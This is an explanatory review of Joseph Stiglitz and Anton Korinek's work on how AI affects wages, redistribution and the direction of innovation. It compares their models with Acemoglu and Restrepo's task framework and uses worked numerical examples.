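# The Influence and Reception of Joseph Stiglitz's Work on the Economics of AI

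## What Korinek and Stiglitz argue about AI, wages and redistribution

Joseph Stiglitz is an American economist at Columbia University who shared the 2001 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for work on markets in which some people know more than others. Since 2017 he has studied the economics of artificial intelligence (AI) with Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia. In their joint analysis, the Korinek–Stiglitz framework, they start from the view that AI is likely to replace a large amount of human labor and that the gains will not necessarily reach the workers who lose from it. Governments can respond by taxing the gains and passing them on (redistribution), or by influencing which technologies companies develop (steering).

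Korinek worked on financial crises early in his career and switched to AI in 2015, as Cole (2026) recounts in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*. He now also heads research on transformative AI at the AI developer Anthropic. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) prepared *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* for a conference in Toronto in September 2017, where the economist Tyler Cowen was their discussant. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organization, issued it as a working paper that December, when Korinek was still at Johns Hopkins University. A lightly revised version became a chapter of the conference volume, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019).

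The argument uses three terms. A labor-saving innovation, as the British economist John Hicks defined it in 1932, lowers the demand for labor at a given wage. A pecuniary externality is a gain or loss that one party's action causes others by changing prices or wages. For example, a company that sells software for reading X-rays takes nothing from radiologists directly, but it may lower what hospitals will pay them. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves some people better off and nobody worse off.

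Korinek and Stiglitz accept that most AI innovations will help workers in at least some jobs, but they expect that across the whole economy AI will mostly replace labor. They cite Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's warning that 47 percent of US jobs are at risk of automation, but they do not estimate the effect themselves, and their formal models assume it. They set out to explain what follows if that expectation is right. "We economists set ourselves too easy a goal", they write, by saying only that progress can make everybody better off, when economists also have to say how it can do so.

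### Five cases

Korinek and Stiglitz argue in their chapter that whether workers must lose from a labor-saving technology depends on what markets and governments can do. They represent the options as a frontier, a curve showing the highest well-being entrepreneurs can reach for each level of workers' well-being.

Suppose first that people could buy insurance against innovation before they knew whether they would turn out to be workers or innovators. Economists and philosophers call this position the "veil of ignorance". Anyone who feared ending up as a displaced worker would buy a policy, and the future winners would in effect sell it. When the technology arrived, the contract would oblige the winners to pay the losers. Workers would come out ahead without any government program, and everybody would have reason to welcome progress.

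Korinek and Stiglitz also consider an economy without this insurance, where markets work well after the innovation and the government can redistribute income at no cost. Since the economy can produce more than before, the winners gain more money than the losers lose, so the government can compensate workers in full and still leave the innovators with a profit. But it may not do so, and in that case Korinek and Stiglitz regard resistance like the Luddites' to textile machinery as rational. They add that where workers are a majority of voters, far-sighted innovators would do well to support redistribution themselves.

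Redistribution usually reduces output, because taxes and transfers change how much people work and invest. If those losses are large enough, no transfer from innovators can fully compensate workers. The innovation then cannot produce a Pareto improvement, and a society that dislikes inequality may judge itself worse off for it. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that AI must lead to this outcome. Patent law, competition policy, and public employment and education programs also affect who gets what, so a government free to change all of them has more ways to compensate workers than one that can only adjust a tax rate. They concede that even these measures may not be enough.

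When markets function badly, the frontier itself can move inward, even if transfers are free. The government could then restore workers to their original position only by making entrepreneurs worse off than they were at the start. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of improvements in farming around the turn of the twentieth century. Crop prices collapsed, and so did farm incomes. Farmers whose land had lost its value could not borrow to move to the cities, and they stopped buying manufactured goods, which hurt city workers too. Korinek and Stiglitz offer this as one interpretation of the Great Depression and say that the case need not describe AI.

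The last case concerns the choice of what to invent. A standard theorem holds that ideal competitive markets lead to an outcome from which no Pareto improvement is possible, but it does not cover innovation, where private profit and social benefit can diverge. Companies may therefore choose technologies that shrink the frontier even though transfers are free, and compensation afterwards cannot make everybody whole. The innovation itself has to be changed, for instance by making it less labor-saving. Korinek and Stiglitz developed this idea in their later work on steering innovation. In 2019 they gave high-frequency trading as an example and thought the case would probably not fit most AI. In the 2017 text they had also written that the case could arise where markets work perfectly once the innovation is in place, a condition they dropped from the published version.

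It is hard to tell which case applies, because we can observe only that some people gained and others lost. Korinek and Stiglitz presume that insurance is missing, transfers are costly and markets are imperfect, but they still think the costs may be low enough for everyone to gain. They offer no measurement to settle the matter.

### Compensation as missing insurance

Korinek and Stiglitz use the hypothetical insurance case to change how readers classify redistribution. They argue that a truly complete market would have included insurance against falling wages, which would have moved money from winners to losers, so a government that makes those payments supplies something the market left out. Opponents of transfers commonly say that compensating the losers from technology interferes with an efficient market. On Korinek and Stiglitz's view, these opponents are judging transfers too late,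 when everyone already knows who is a worker and who is an innovator.

Korinek and Stiglitz give several reasons why nobody sells workers insurance against AI. Workers, or perhaps their ancestors, would have needed to buy it before AI was a serious prospect. Once AI can be described precisely enough for a contract, its arrival is already somewhat likely, which makes the premium burdensome. Innovators, the natural sellers, also know more than workers about what is coming. And if innovators gave up all their returns to insure workers, they would have little reason to innovate, so full insurance would lead to stagnation.

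A tax on successful innovators after the fact raises the same incentive problem, since it could discourage effort just as much as an insurance contract signed in advance. Korinek and Stiglitz reply in a footnote that innovators have motives other than money, and that insurance or redistribution can be partial. They see little reason to think that Bill Gates would have innovated or invested much less had he known that the government would take half of his returns above $10 billion. This is plausible for a handful of very large fortunes, but it relies on intuition and does not show how high a tax on ordinary technology companies could go.

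The AI argument builds on a 1986 result by Stiglitz and Bruce Greenwald, who showed that pecuniary externalities can cause inefficiency when insurance markets are incomplete or information is imperfect. Economists have long held that such externalities are otherwise compatible with Pareto efficiency, because a lower wage hurts the worker but helps the employer, and output need not fall. But redistribution improves efficiency only when judged from behind the veil of ignorance, by people who do not yet know their place in the economy. Once AI has arrived, a transfer from a shareholder to a truck driver makes the shareholder worse off. Someone who rejects the veil as a standard can still favor the transfer, but will have to defend it on grounds of fairness.

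### Rents and factor prices

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that technology raises inequality through two channels. The first is innovators' rents, the income they earn beyond the cost of innovating. Many people can use the same software without using it up, but patents and trade secrets let its owner exclude others and charge for access. Innovators earn rents where few people have the skills to innovate, or where the first company in a market can deter rivals. Open competition among equally able innovators drives the expected rent to zero, but as in a lottery, a few still win enormous sums while a great many earn little.

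Governments can tax these rents, enforce competition law, fund research publicly and keep the returns, or give workers shares in companies. They can also change how long patents last. Korinek and Stiglitz sketch a small model in which longer patents encourage companies to build more machines that replace workers, while a tax on capital pays for transfers to workers. If there is no patent protection to begin with, the government in this model can lengthen patents somewhat and raise the tax enough to keep workers as well off as before, provided the supply of capital does not fall too sharply in response.

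The other channel is changes in factor prices, meaning wages and the returns to capital and land. These changes affect people who have nothing to do with the innovation. Self-driving cars will probably lower drivers' wages, while AI has already raised those of computer scientists. As possible responses, Korinek and Stiglitz list wage subsidies, tax credits for low earners, higher minimum wages where employers have too much bargaining power, and more public employment. They also favor a carbon tax, which would raise revenue and encourage inventors to save natural resources instead of labor.

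### What one more machine does

To isolate the effect on factor prices, the authors examine what they call worker-replacing progress, the extreme case in which machines are perfect substitutes for human labor. Output is

Y = F(K, H + M),

where K is traditional capital such as buildings and equipment, H is human labor and M is machine labor. Only the sum of H and M matters, so a unit of machine labor earns the same wage as a unit of human labor. The production function has constant returns to scale: doubling both K and H + M doubles Y. (Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo instead divide production into tasks, some of which machines take over.)

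Under competition each unit of labor earns a wage w equal to what one more unit would add to output, and each unit of capital earns a return r on the same principle. With constant returns, these payments use up output exactly:

w(H + M) + rK = Y.

Now add one small unit of machine labor. Output rises by w, and the new machine's owner receives w. Nothing is left over for anyone else, so any change in what the existing workers, machines and capital earn must cancel out:

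(H + M) × (change in w) + K × (change in r) = 0.

Labor has become more plentiful relative to capital, so the wage falls and the return to capital rises. Capital owners gain exactly what existing labor loses. Existing labor includes the machines already at work, so their owners lose alongside human workers.

For example, let Y = √(K(H + M)), where K and H are both 100 and machines cost nothing to make. With this function, capital and labor each receive half of output. Without machines, output is 100 and the wage is 0.50. The first machine earns about 0.50, lowers the 100 workers' combined wages by about 0.25, and raises capital owners' income by about 0.25. The table shows the effect of raising M from 0 to 44.

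| Income | No machines | 44 machines | 44 machines, with transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 50.0 | 41.7 | 50.0 |
| Capital owners | 50.0 | 60.0 | 51.7 |
| Machine owners | 0.0 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Total output | 100.0 | 120.0 | 120.0 |

The economy is a fifth richer, but its workers are a sixth poorer. A transfer of 8.3 from capital owners would make up the workers' loss and still leave those owners 1.7 better off than before, without taking anything from the machine owners.

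Capital gains 10 here, which equals the 8.3 that humans lose plus the 1.7 that the earlier machines lose, consistent with the zero-sum result. If every machine had kept the wage it earned on arrival, machine owners would receive 20, the whole increase in output. They receive 18.3 because each new machine lowered the wage of those before it.

All this assumes that wages can fall freely. If they cannot, part of the loss becomes unemployment. Employers may keep pay above the market level because workers who feel cheated put in less effort. Stiglitz had developed this idea, called efficiency wages, decades earlier. Workers may also lose jobs faster than they can find or train for new ones.

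### The long run

The example holds capital at 100, but a higher return attracts investment. If capital also grows to 144, output reaches 144 and the wage returns to 0.50. Human workers again earn 50, while capital owners earn 72 and machine owners 22. Workers' share of income, however, has dropped from half to about 35 percent, and it would keep falling toward zero as capital and machines multiplied. Korinek and Stiglitz consider this outcome tolerable if people care about what they earn and not how it compares with what others earn. Where both capital and labor are cheap enough to reproduce, the economy can grow exponentially by accumulating them, without further inventions.

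The adjustment may be slow. Korinek and Stiglitz cite work by Andrew Berg, Edward Buffie and Luis-Felipe Zanna in which capital takes decades to catch up after a major labor-saving advance, and demand for human labor typically dips in the meantime. In the extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030.

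Wages do not recover if production needs something in fixed supply, such as land. If land, fixed at 100, replaces capital in the example and machine labor grows to 9,900, output rises to 1,000 but the wage falls to 0.05. Human workers together earn 5, down from 50, and landowners receive 500. Scarce land can also hurt workers whose wages hold steady, because richer people outbid them for housing near the city center and leave them with a longer commute.

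As labor's share of income shrinks, inventors have less to gain from saving labor and more from saving other inputs. Korinek and Stiglitz expect this to slow the decline in labor's share, though perhaps not enough to prevent machines from fully replacing people. In the most speculative part of the chapter, they imagine AI systems that act for themselves and bid against humans for land and energy. They suggest protecting humans by forbidding them to sell their holdings of such resources to the machines.

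### Taxing windfalls and fixed factors

Scarcity of land hurts workers in the long run, but a tax on land can compensate them. Most taxes discourage whatever is taxed, but landowners cannot respond to a tax on unimproved land by supplying less of it, so the tax redistributes income without changing production. In the land example, transferring 45 of the landowners' 500 to workers would bring workers back to 50 and leave the owners with 455, up from 50 before the machines. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that even technology that fully replaces workers can be a Pareto improvement, as long as a government can levy taxes of this kind.

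Korinek and Stiglitz extend the reasoning to capital that already exists when AI arrives. Its owners invested expecting the old return and did nothing to earn the increase, so taxing away the windfall cannot undo their investment. They caution that the government must be able to tell old capital, which is earning a windfall, from new capital, which a tax would discourage. The distinction matters because growth in new capital brings wages back up when no fixed factor prevents it. A windfall tax also has to come as a surprise, because investors who expect it will treat it as a tax on what they are about to build.

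Korinek and Lockwood (2026) examine these difficulties further in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. They separate the normal return to capital, which investors require before they will invest, from rents above it. Taxing the normal return slows capital accumulation, but taxing rents does not. They count land, radio spectrum and unique datasets among the fixed factors that yield rents. In theory, a government could tax only rents by letting companies deduct investments immediately but not interest, and taxing what remains. It would then have to share losses as fully as gains, which is hard in practice. A very high profit may also be the reward for a risk on which most investors lost money, rather than a rent. Korinek and Lockwood think taxes on fixed factors raise only limited revenue in today's economy, but expect them to become more valuable as labor's share of income declines.

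## Worker-replacing AI compared with Acemoglu and Restrepo's so-so technologies

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who have studied automation together for years, agree with Korinek and Stiglitz that new technology can lower wages even while it makes an economy richer. But Acemoglu and Restrepo worry most about "so-so technologies", which cost only a little less than the workers they replace, while Korinek and Stiglitz worry most about cheap machines that can do everything a person can.

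### The task model

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat production as a set of tasks, such as welding a car door or answering a customer's call. Companies give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. When a machine takes over a task, the demand for labor falls because people no longer do that work (the displacement effect). But cheaper production also leads companies to produce more, which raises the demand for labor in tasks that machines cannot do (the productivity effect).

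Technology can also create new tasks, such as programming machine tools. If people do these tasks better than machines, labor recovers some of its losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate these effects from industry-level data. They attribute the slow growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, a weaker contribution from new tasks, and slower productivity growth.

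The evidence on new tasks has since improved. In *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded that July, Acemoglu concedes to Tyler Cowen that he and Restrepo lacked good measures of new tasks. He prefers later work by his MIT colleague David Autor and coauthors, and says that 40 to 50 percent of the work Americans do today relates to tasks that were new in the postwar period.

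A simple version of the model shows when automation lowers wages. Suppose that companies spend the same amount on every task, whoever or whatever does it. Labor's share of income then equals the share of tasks that people do, and

wage = labor's share of tasks × output per worker.

Suppose automation cuts labor's share of tasks from 60 to 56 percent. If output stayed the same, wages would fall by 6.7 percent. They would rise only if output grew by more than 7.1 percent, since 60 divided by 56 is about 1.071. The table sets output per worker at 100 before automation.

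| Case | Labor's share of tasks | Output per worker | Wage | Change in wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60% | 100.0 | 60.0 | |
| Automation adds 2% to output | 56% | 102.0 | 57.1 | −4.8% |
| Automation adds 7.1% | 56% | 107.1 | 60.0 | 0 |
| Automation adds 15% | 56% | 115.0 | 64.4 | +7.3% |
| Automation adds 2%, then new tasks appear | 60% | 102.0 | 61.2 | +2.0% |

A so-so technology, such as supermarket self-checkout, is automation that displaces workers but raises productivity only a little, as in the row with a 2 percent gain. Companies have a reason to install such machines as soon as they are slightly cheaper than workers, so widespread adoption does not prove that the productivity gain is large. The last row shows how new tasks can undo the harm to workers, even if those tasks add nothing to output themselves.

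In this version of the model, even fairly good machines lower wages, although the term "so-so" may suggest that only very poor ones do. With fixed amounts of labor and capital, the percentage gain in output is roughly the share of tasks automated multiplied by the natural logarithm of the workers' cost divided by the machines' cost. A 2 percent gain means that machines do the automated tasks for a little over half of what workers cost. The machines would have to cost about a sixth as much as workers to leave wages unchanged, and about 3 percent as much to produce the 15 percent gain.

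### When better machines help workers

Suppose that the machines already doing 44 percent of tasks become cheaper to run but take over no new ones. Output rises, labor's share stays at 56 percent, and wages rise in proportion to output. In the Korinek–Stiglitz model, where machine labor adds to human labor, the same improvement lets companies use more machines, which compete with every worker. If land or another fixed factor limits production, wages keep falling as the number of machines grows.

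The models differ mainly because Acemoglu and Restrepo usually assume that people keep some tasks. Workers then gain from cheap machines as an architect gains from cheap building materials, because more clients can afford to build and they still need an architect. If a machine can do the architect's job just as well, the architect can earn no more than the machine costs. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model allows for this outcome as an extreme case. In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), they show that if capital is cheap enough relative to labor in the long run, the economy ends up automating every task.

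New tasks help workers only if people can do them better or more cheaply than machines, as they usually could over the past two centuries. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that each earlier wave of automation left large areas of work only humans could do, first because machines supplied only muscle power and later because computers handled only standardized data. They take seriously the possibility that AI will leave none. If so, a new occupation would create work for machines as readily as for people, and the postwar record would be a poor guide to whether new tasks will help workers.

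The effect on wages also depends on whether capital adjusts. The wage losses in the table assume a fixed stock of capital, whose owners keep part of the savings from automation. If higher returns attract investment until the return falls back to its old level, those savings go to workers instead. The machine that does its tasks for a little over half the workers' cost would then raise wages by about 4 percent instead of lowering them by 4.8 percent. In the Korinek–Stiglitz example, the same adjustment only returns wages to their original level.

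So-so automation is therefore most harmful while capital is still adjusting. That period could last most of a working life, since the adjustment takes decades in simulations that Korinek and Stiglitz cite.

### Why markets choose the wrong technology

Both pairs of economists argue that companies develop too much technology that replaces workers, but for different reasons. In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo partly blame the US tax code, which taxes employment and subsidizes investment in equipment. A company may therefore automate a job even when the machine costs more than the worker before tax.

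In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) adds that labor market imperfections can push wages above the social cost of labor, which is what workers could produce elsewhere. For example, suppose a company pays a worker $30 an hour, and the worker would produce $24 an hour in the next best job. A machine that does the work for $27 an hour saves the company $3 an hour but costs the economy $3 an hour. Such automation is worse than so-so because it reduces total output.

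Such a bias can also grow over time. In Acemoglu's model, scientists choose between two technologies, and past advances in one make further advances in it easier. Each scientist takes the others' choices as given and has no reason to consider how their own choice affects later research. A small initial advantage for automation can therefore draw more and more research into it.

Acemoglu lists other reasons why research may go in the wrong direction. Companies favor technologies they can sell at a high markup over cost. Researchers may chase prestige, and he suggests that many in computing most admire programs that match human performance. Researchers may also fail to coordinate on a better approach. Finally, market incentives don't reflect any concern that society has about inequality.

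He measures only markups and externalities (costs and benefits that prices leave out), because a government could correct these without guessing which untried technology will succeed. He re-estimates studies of automation, medical research and car engines, and combines the results with rough figures for markups and social costs. He concludes that the distortions are probably large in all three fields, but calls the evidence suggestive.

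Acemoglu's concern about inequality is close to the Korinek–Stiglitz argument, but his formal model leaves that concern out. It assumes that a single representative household receives all labor income, so one worker's loss and another's gain end up in the same budget. Korinek and Stiglitz consider workers with separate budgets. They argue that markets can lead to bad choices even if taxes are neutral and wages equal the social cost of labor, because displaced workers have no insurance and transfers to them are costly.

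If a government could compensate every displaced worker at no cost, Korinek and Stiglitz would lose most of their case for discouraging labor-saving AI, but Acemoglu would still want to stop companies from paying $27 to replace $24 worth of labor. A perfectly neutral tax code would answer one of his main complaints, but it would not help a truck driver whose skills had lost their value.

Korinek and Stiglitz agree with Acemoglu more on policy than on the reasons for it. Korinek and Stiglitz propose ending the tax deduction for interest and taxing capital, so that inventors try to save capital instead of labor. Acemoglu also wants to reduce the tax advantage of machines. But Korinek and Stiglitz rely on growth in capital to bring wages back up, and a tax on capital would slow that growth. They do not work out how to balance the two effects.

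Both sides also see a role for government in health care and education, where it pays for much of the work. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest using well-paid public jobs to raise wages elsewhere. In his recent work, Acemoglu puts more emphasis on investing in tools that help nurses and teachers do more.

### Who cites whom

In their 2017 paper, Korinek and Stiglitz cite Acemoglu and Restrepo's first working paper on the race between machines and workers, along with two older papers by Acemoglu. These citations are in two footnotes to a passage on how inventors decide whether to save labor or capital, not in the discussion of wages. Korinek and Stiglitz also cite Restrepo's separate work on workers whose skills no longer match the available jobs.

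Korinek and Stiglitz (2020), in *Steering Technological Progress*, move closer to Acemoglu and Restrepo's subject by asking how to guide innovation so that it raises demand for labor and creates better-paying jobs. *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an Institute for New Economic Thinking essay on the same question, warns that many current innovations are labor-saving, citing Acemoglu and Restrepo's research on industrial robots.

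There is less sign of influence in the other direction. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu reviews dozens of works on the direction of technology without naming Korinek and Stiglitz. The omission is notable because the subject is so close to theirs, though he or Restrepo may cite them elsewhere. Both pairs build on the same older research, including Hicks's 1932 work and a group of papers from the 1960s on how the costs of labor and capital guide invention.

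Acemoglu criticizes the 1960s papers for relying on ad hoc rules about how technology responds to costs, because the choice of rule determined the result. Although he does not direct the criticism at Korinek and Stiglitz, it also bears on them, because they use this literature to argue that inventors will lose interest in saving labor as labor's share of income shrinks. They also cite Acemoglu's later models in support, so their argument does not rest entirely on the older papers.

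### Acemoglu and Korinek on AI in 2026

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They distinguish five kinds of technology: those that make labor more productive, those that make capital more productive, those that automate tasks, those that let less expert people do expert work, and those that create new tasks. Only technologies that create new tasks are unambiguously pro-worker.

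They illustrate the definition with aircraft maintenance. One imaginary AI system watches through a camera on a technician's hard hat and gives instructions so simple that airlines no longer need trained mechanics. Another analyzes the data and photographs that a trained mechanic uploads, recommends tests, and creates practice cases like those in a flight simulator. Both might cut the cost of repairs, but only the second makes the mechanic's training more valuable.

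This is a stricter test than the one Korinek and Stiglitz apply. The hard-hat system could increase the demand for labor if cheaper maintenance led airlines to hire many more technicians. It would then not be labor-saving in Hicks's sense, but it would still fail the pro-worker test because it makes expertise unnecessary. The economist Joshua Gans objects in *WTF is pro worker AI* that even after reading the paper he does not know what the term means.

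Acemoglu told Cowen that the effort to make AI pro-worker has to start with the aspirations of technology companies, with public policy in a supporting role. He does not want a regulator to decide which AI systems are pro-worker. He also rejects the idea that technology alone determines how jobs change. He says that when carmakers in Japan, South Korea and, to some extent, Germany installed robots, they redesigned jobs and created new tasks that American companies did not.

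Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to automate many jobs in customer service, driving, translation and coding, but they think that in many more cases it will work better as a collaborator than as a replacement. They argue that a system that works alone must be almost flawless, as nobody would accept a spreadsheet that produced made-up numbers. A doctor, however, can benefit from an imperfect instrument. Modern AI does not follow fixed rules, which makes it useful for questions of judgment but harder to trust on its own.

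This argument becomes weaker as AI systems become more reliable, and the paper allows for that by describing the core tasks of teachers, health care workers and craft workers as unsuited to full automation "at least at present". The comparison with a doctor's instrument also assumes that the doctor still adds something. Once a system makes fewer mistakes alone than with a person checking it, employers have less reason to keep the person.

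By July 2026, Acemoglu had partly changed his mind. He told Cowen that AI models had advanced faster than he expected when he wrote his 2024 paper forecasting a small effect on productivity, but that the applications ordinary businesses need had developed "pretty sluggishly". He would raise his estimate, "but not radically". He said AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could speed up the development of those applications within two or three years, which would be a "game-changer".

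Korinek gives much more weight to the possibility that people will have few tasks left. In slides with the same title as their 2020 draft, Korinek and Stiglitz (2022) warned that AI "threatens most (all?) labor with redundancy". Korinek and Lockwood ask how a government should tax artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems that operate autonomously. They compare this to deciding how much to harvest from a growing resource. A higher tax now leaves less to grow, so the best rate depends on how much people value the present over the future. They are preparing for a possible outcome and do not forecast when it will arrive.

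Acemoglu and his coauthors regard the pursuit of AGI as part of the problem. They describe the AI community as having an ideology whose highest goal is machines that surpass all human abilities, and want it to build tools for workers instead. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in a new version of *Steering Technological Progress*, also favor guiding innovation toward workers' needs, but they would have governments rely more on redistribution once technology has reduced the value of labor far enough.

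## Steering innovation: the argument, its limits and its influence

In 2017 Korinek and Stiglitz mostly asked how a government could compensate workers for technologies that already existed. In *Steering Technological Progress*, which they began circulating in 2020, they ask which technologies a society should develop. In the April 2020 draft, they started from the premise that every able-bodied worker should be able to get a well-paying job. Large transfers to people without work might not last politically, and jobs give people meaning as well as income.

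They kept the same framework in their August 2021 version. In versions from May 2025 and March 2026, they turned to how much a government should rely on steering and how much on redistribution, a question they had left open.

### Which technologies to tax

Korinek and Stiglitz imagine a government planner that can choose the economy's technology but cannot transfer money between people. If transfers cost nothing, the planner would pick whichever technology produced the most and then share out the proceeds. Without transfers, it can change people's incomes only by changing what their labor and capital earn. It therefore accepts some lost output in exchange for a technology that raises poorer people's earnings, which competing companies have no reason to do.

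The planner can get companies to choose the technology it prefers by taxing each technology at the rate

τ = −F_ℓA · Cov(u′, ℓ).

Here F_ℓA is the change in what each factor of production, such as an hour of warehouse work or a unit of capital, earns when companies advance technology A slightly. Marginal utility, u′, is the extra well-being a person gets from one more dollar, which is higher for poorer people, and ℓ is the amount of each factor a person owns. The covariance is positive for a factor that belongs mainly to people with high marginal utility and negative for one that belongs mainly to the rich.

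Suppose a robot lowers warehouse wages and raises the return on capital. Warehouse workers are poorer than average, so the covariance for their labor is positive, and the fall in their wage makes F_ℓA negative. The minus sign in the formula makes the product a positive tax. The gain to capital owners raises the tax further because the covariance for capital is negative. The planner therefore taxes technologies that lower the pay of factors held by those who need income most, and subsidizes technologies that raise it. If everyone valued an extra dollar equally, the tax would be zero.

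In the 2025 version, Korinek and Stiglitz apply this reasoning to robots that replace workers one for one. Companies buy robots until the wage falls to what a robot costs, so a tax on robots raises the wage. As in the earlier example of worker-replacing progress, suppose there are 100 workers, 100 units of capital and a wage of 0.50 without robots. If robots cost 0.40, companies use 56 of them and workers earn 40 in total. A tax of 0.05 per robot cuts the number to 23. Workers then earn 45 and receive another 1.2 in tax revenue, while the economy's income after paying for robots falls from 102.5 to 101.7. A planner who cared little enough about workers would set no tax.

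### How much automation to give up

Korinek and Stiglitz also apply the planner's problem to a task model inspired by Acemoglu and Restrepo. Capital does a share A of all tasks and labor does the rest. With K units of capital and L units of labor, each spread evenly over its tasks, output is

F = (K/A)^A × (L/(1−A))^(1−A).

Capital earns the share A of output and labor earns 1−A. The market automates the share of tasks that maximizes output, K/(K+L), which is 40 percent with 40 units of capital and 60 of labor.

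| Share of tasks automated | Output | Labor's income | Capital's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (market) | 100.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| 30% | 97.9 | 68.5 | 29.4 |
| 17% | 88.3 | 73.3 | 15.0 |
| 5% | 71.7 | 68.1 | 3.6 |

Cutting automation from 40 to 30 percent costs the economy 2.1 and raises labor's income by 8.5. A planner who counted everyone equally would choose roughly this cut if there were nearly four workers for each capital owner and well-being rose with the logarithm of income.

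Holding automation back helps workers only up to a point. Their income peaks when machines do about 17 percent of tasks. Below that level, they lose more from lower output than they gain from a larger share of it, so even a planner who cared only about workers would automate some tasks. Korinek and Stiglitz add that a society can lower the automated share by inventing new tasks for people, without blocking any machine.

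### When better machines raise wages

Korinek and Stiglitz show that making workers more productive can hurt them if capital and labor are complements, meaning that companies cannot easily replace one with the other. Most economists who have studied the question assume that they are complements. In that case, a planner who wants higher wages should favor innovations that augment capital, so that one machine can do the work of several.

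Suppose that the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily companies can swap labor for capital, is 0.5, and that labor and capital each earn 25 at first. Doubling the productivity of either raises output from 50 to 66.7. If labor becomes twice as productive, its income falls from 25 to 22.2, because the economy now has plenty of labor and too few machines for it to work with. If capital becomes twice as productive, labor's income rises to 44.4.

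Korinek and Stiglitz think something like the first case happened to taxi drivers. Drivers used to spend much of their time looking for passengers. Ride-sharing platforms let them carry more passengers in the same hours. The effective supply of driving therefore rose more than demand, and drivers' earnings seem to have fallen.

This result is awkward for the authors' leading example of labor-friendly AI, the intelligent assistant. They class augmented-reality headsets and navigation systems, which guide factory workers and drivers respectively, as labor-augmenting. By their own reasoning, such tools lower wages unless demand for the work responds strongly enough. They also warn that people who depend on an assistant may lose skills and mechanically follow its instructions.

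The advice to improve capital also has a limit, since it does not cover machines that replace workers. Such machines can lower wages, as in the earlier example.

### Bargaining power, prices and the quality of work

Companies may also choose technology to weaken workers' bargaining position. An employee who is the only person able to do a job can demand a high wage, so an employer may prefer a less productive process that anyone can learn. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that conveyor belts and standardized fast-food kitchens are examples. In their model, a planner who puts more weight on workers chooses more specialized production, which raises output as well as workers' power. Employers can also strengthen their position with contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor, or with training of little use elsewhere.

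Technology also affects workers through the prices they pay. The sections on economies with many goods were unfinished in the 2020 draft, but by 2025 Korinek and Stiglitz had derived a tax rule that subtracts changes in the prices people pay from changes in what they earn. An innovation that makes food cheaper can therefore deserve a subsidy even if it does not raise wages, because poor households spend a larger share of their income on food.

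Finally, a job can be interesting, lonely or humiliating. In the 2020 model, wages do not reflect these differences, so companies ignore them when they choose a technology. A planner would give up some output for technology that makes work more satisfying. The planner gives the experience of work more weight relative to pay as people become richer, for example through a universal basic income.

Korinek and Stiglitz name several groups that could steer innovation. Developers could consider how their products affect wages, just as many already accept lower profits to avoid biased algorithms. Unions and works councils could influence which machines their companies buy. Governments could consider the effects on workers when they fund AI research, and could lower taxes on labor. They concede that the more fundamental an innovation is, the harder it is to foresee whom it will help. They suggest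 that governments commit in advance to taxes or subsidies that take effect once the results are clear.

### When steering stops helping

The planner in the 2020 draft cannot make transfers, but real governments can make them at a cost. In the 2025 version, Korinek and Stiglitz let the planner both steer innovation and make transfers. The planner then steers only as long as the lost output costs less than helping the same people with transfers.

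In the task example, reducing automation from 40 to 39 percent wastes only about 2 cents of each dollar that capital owners give up, but reducing it from 31 to 30 percent wastes about 37 cents. If transfers waste 20 cents per dollar, the least wasteful policy is to steer automation down to about 35 percent and provide any further help through transfers. A country with an efficient welfare state should therefore steer less than one where transfers are wasteful.

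The balance between steering and redistribution also changes as labor loses value. Falling wages at first strengthen the case for steering, because workers need larger transfers and, in the model, each additional dollar of transfers wastes more than the last. But steering works by raising the value of labor, so it achieves less as that value falls. A tool that makes an hour of work 10 percent more valuable adds $3 to a wage of $30 but only 3 cents to a wage of 30 cents. Beyond a critical threshold this effect dominates, and in the 2026 version Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that policy should shift toward redistribution. They define the threshold by how the cost of transfers varies with labor's productivity, which does not identify the wage or year at which a government should change course.

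Steering still has a purpose after that, but its aim changes. In the limiting case, where labor is worth nothing, only people who enjoy some work keep working, and they do so without pay. The planner then judges technologies by whether they directly improve people's lives.

In the Institute for New Economic Thinking essay, Korinek argues that steering can "buy time" to build other ways of distributing income. If machines eventually do almost everything for less than it costs to keep a worker alive, he thinks it would be best to phase out work gradually. He suggests a "Seed Universal Income" that grows with income from sources other than labor. This is far from the 2020 premise that everyone able to work should have a well-paying job. But the worry behind that premise, that large transfers may be politically fragile, still applies when most people depend on them.

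### Who has taken up the argument

The database EconPapers counted 64 citations of Korinek and Stiglitz's 2017 working paper as of May 31, 2026. As of April 9, it listed none for the 2026 version of their steering paper, which was then only a month old. The related database IDEAS listed one work citing Korinek and Stiglitz on steering, Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. These figures understate the steering paper's reach because some authors cite earlier drafts. IDEAS also lists Fulvio Castellacci's 2023 survey of research on innovation and social welfare as citing Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz's *Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth* (2021), which is one of several papers that extend the framework to developing countries.

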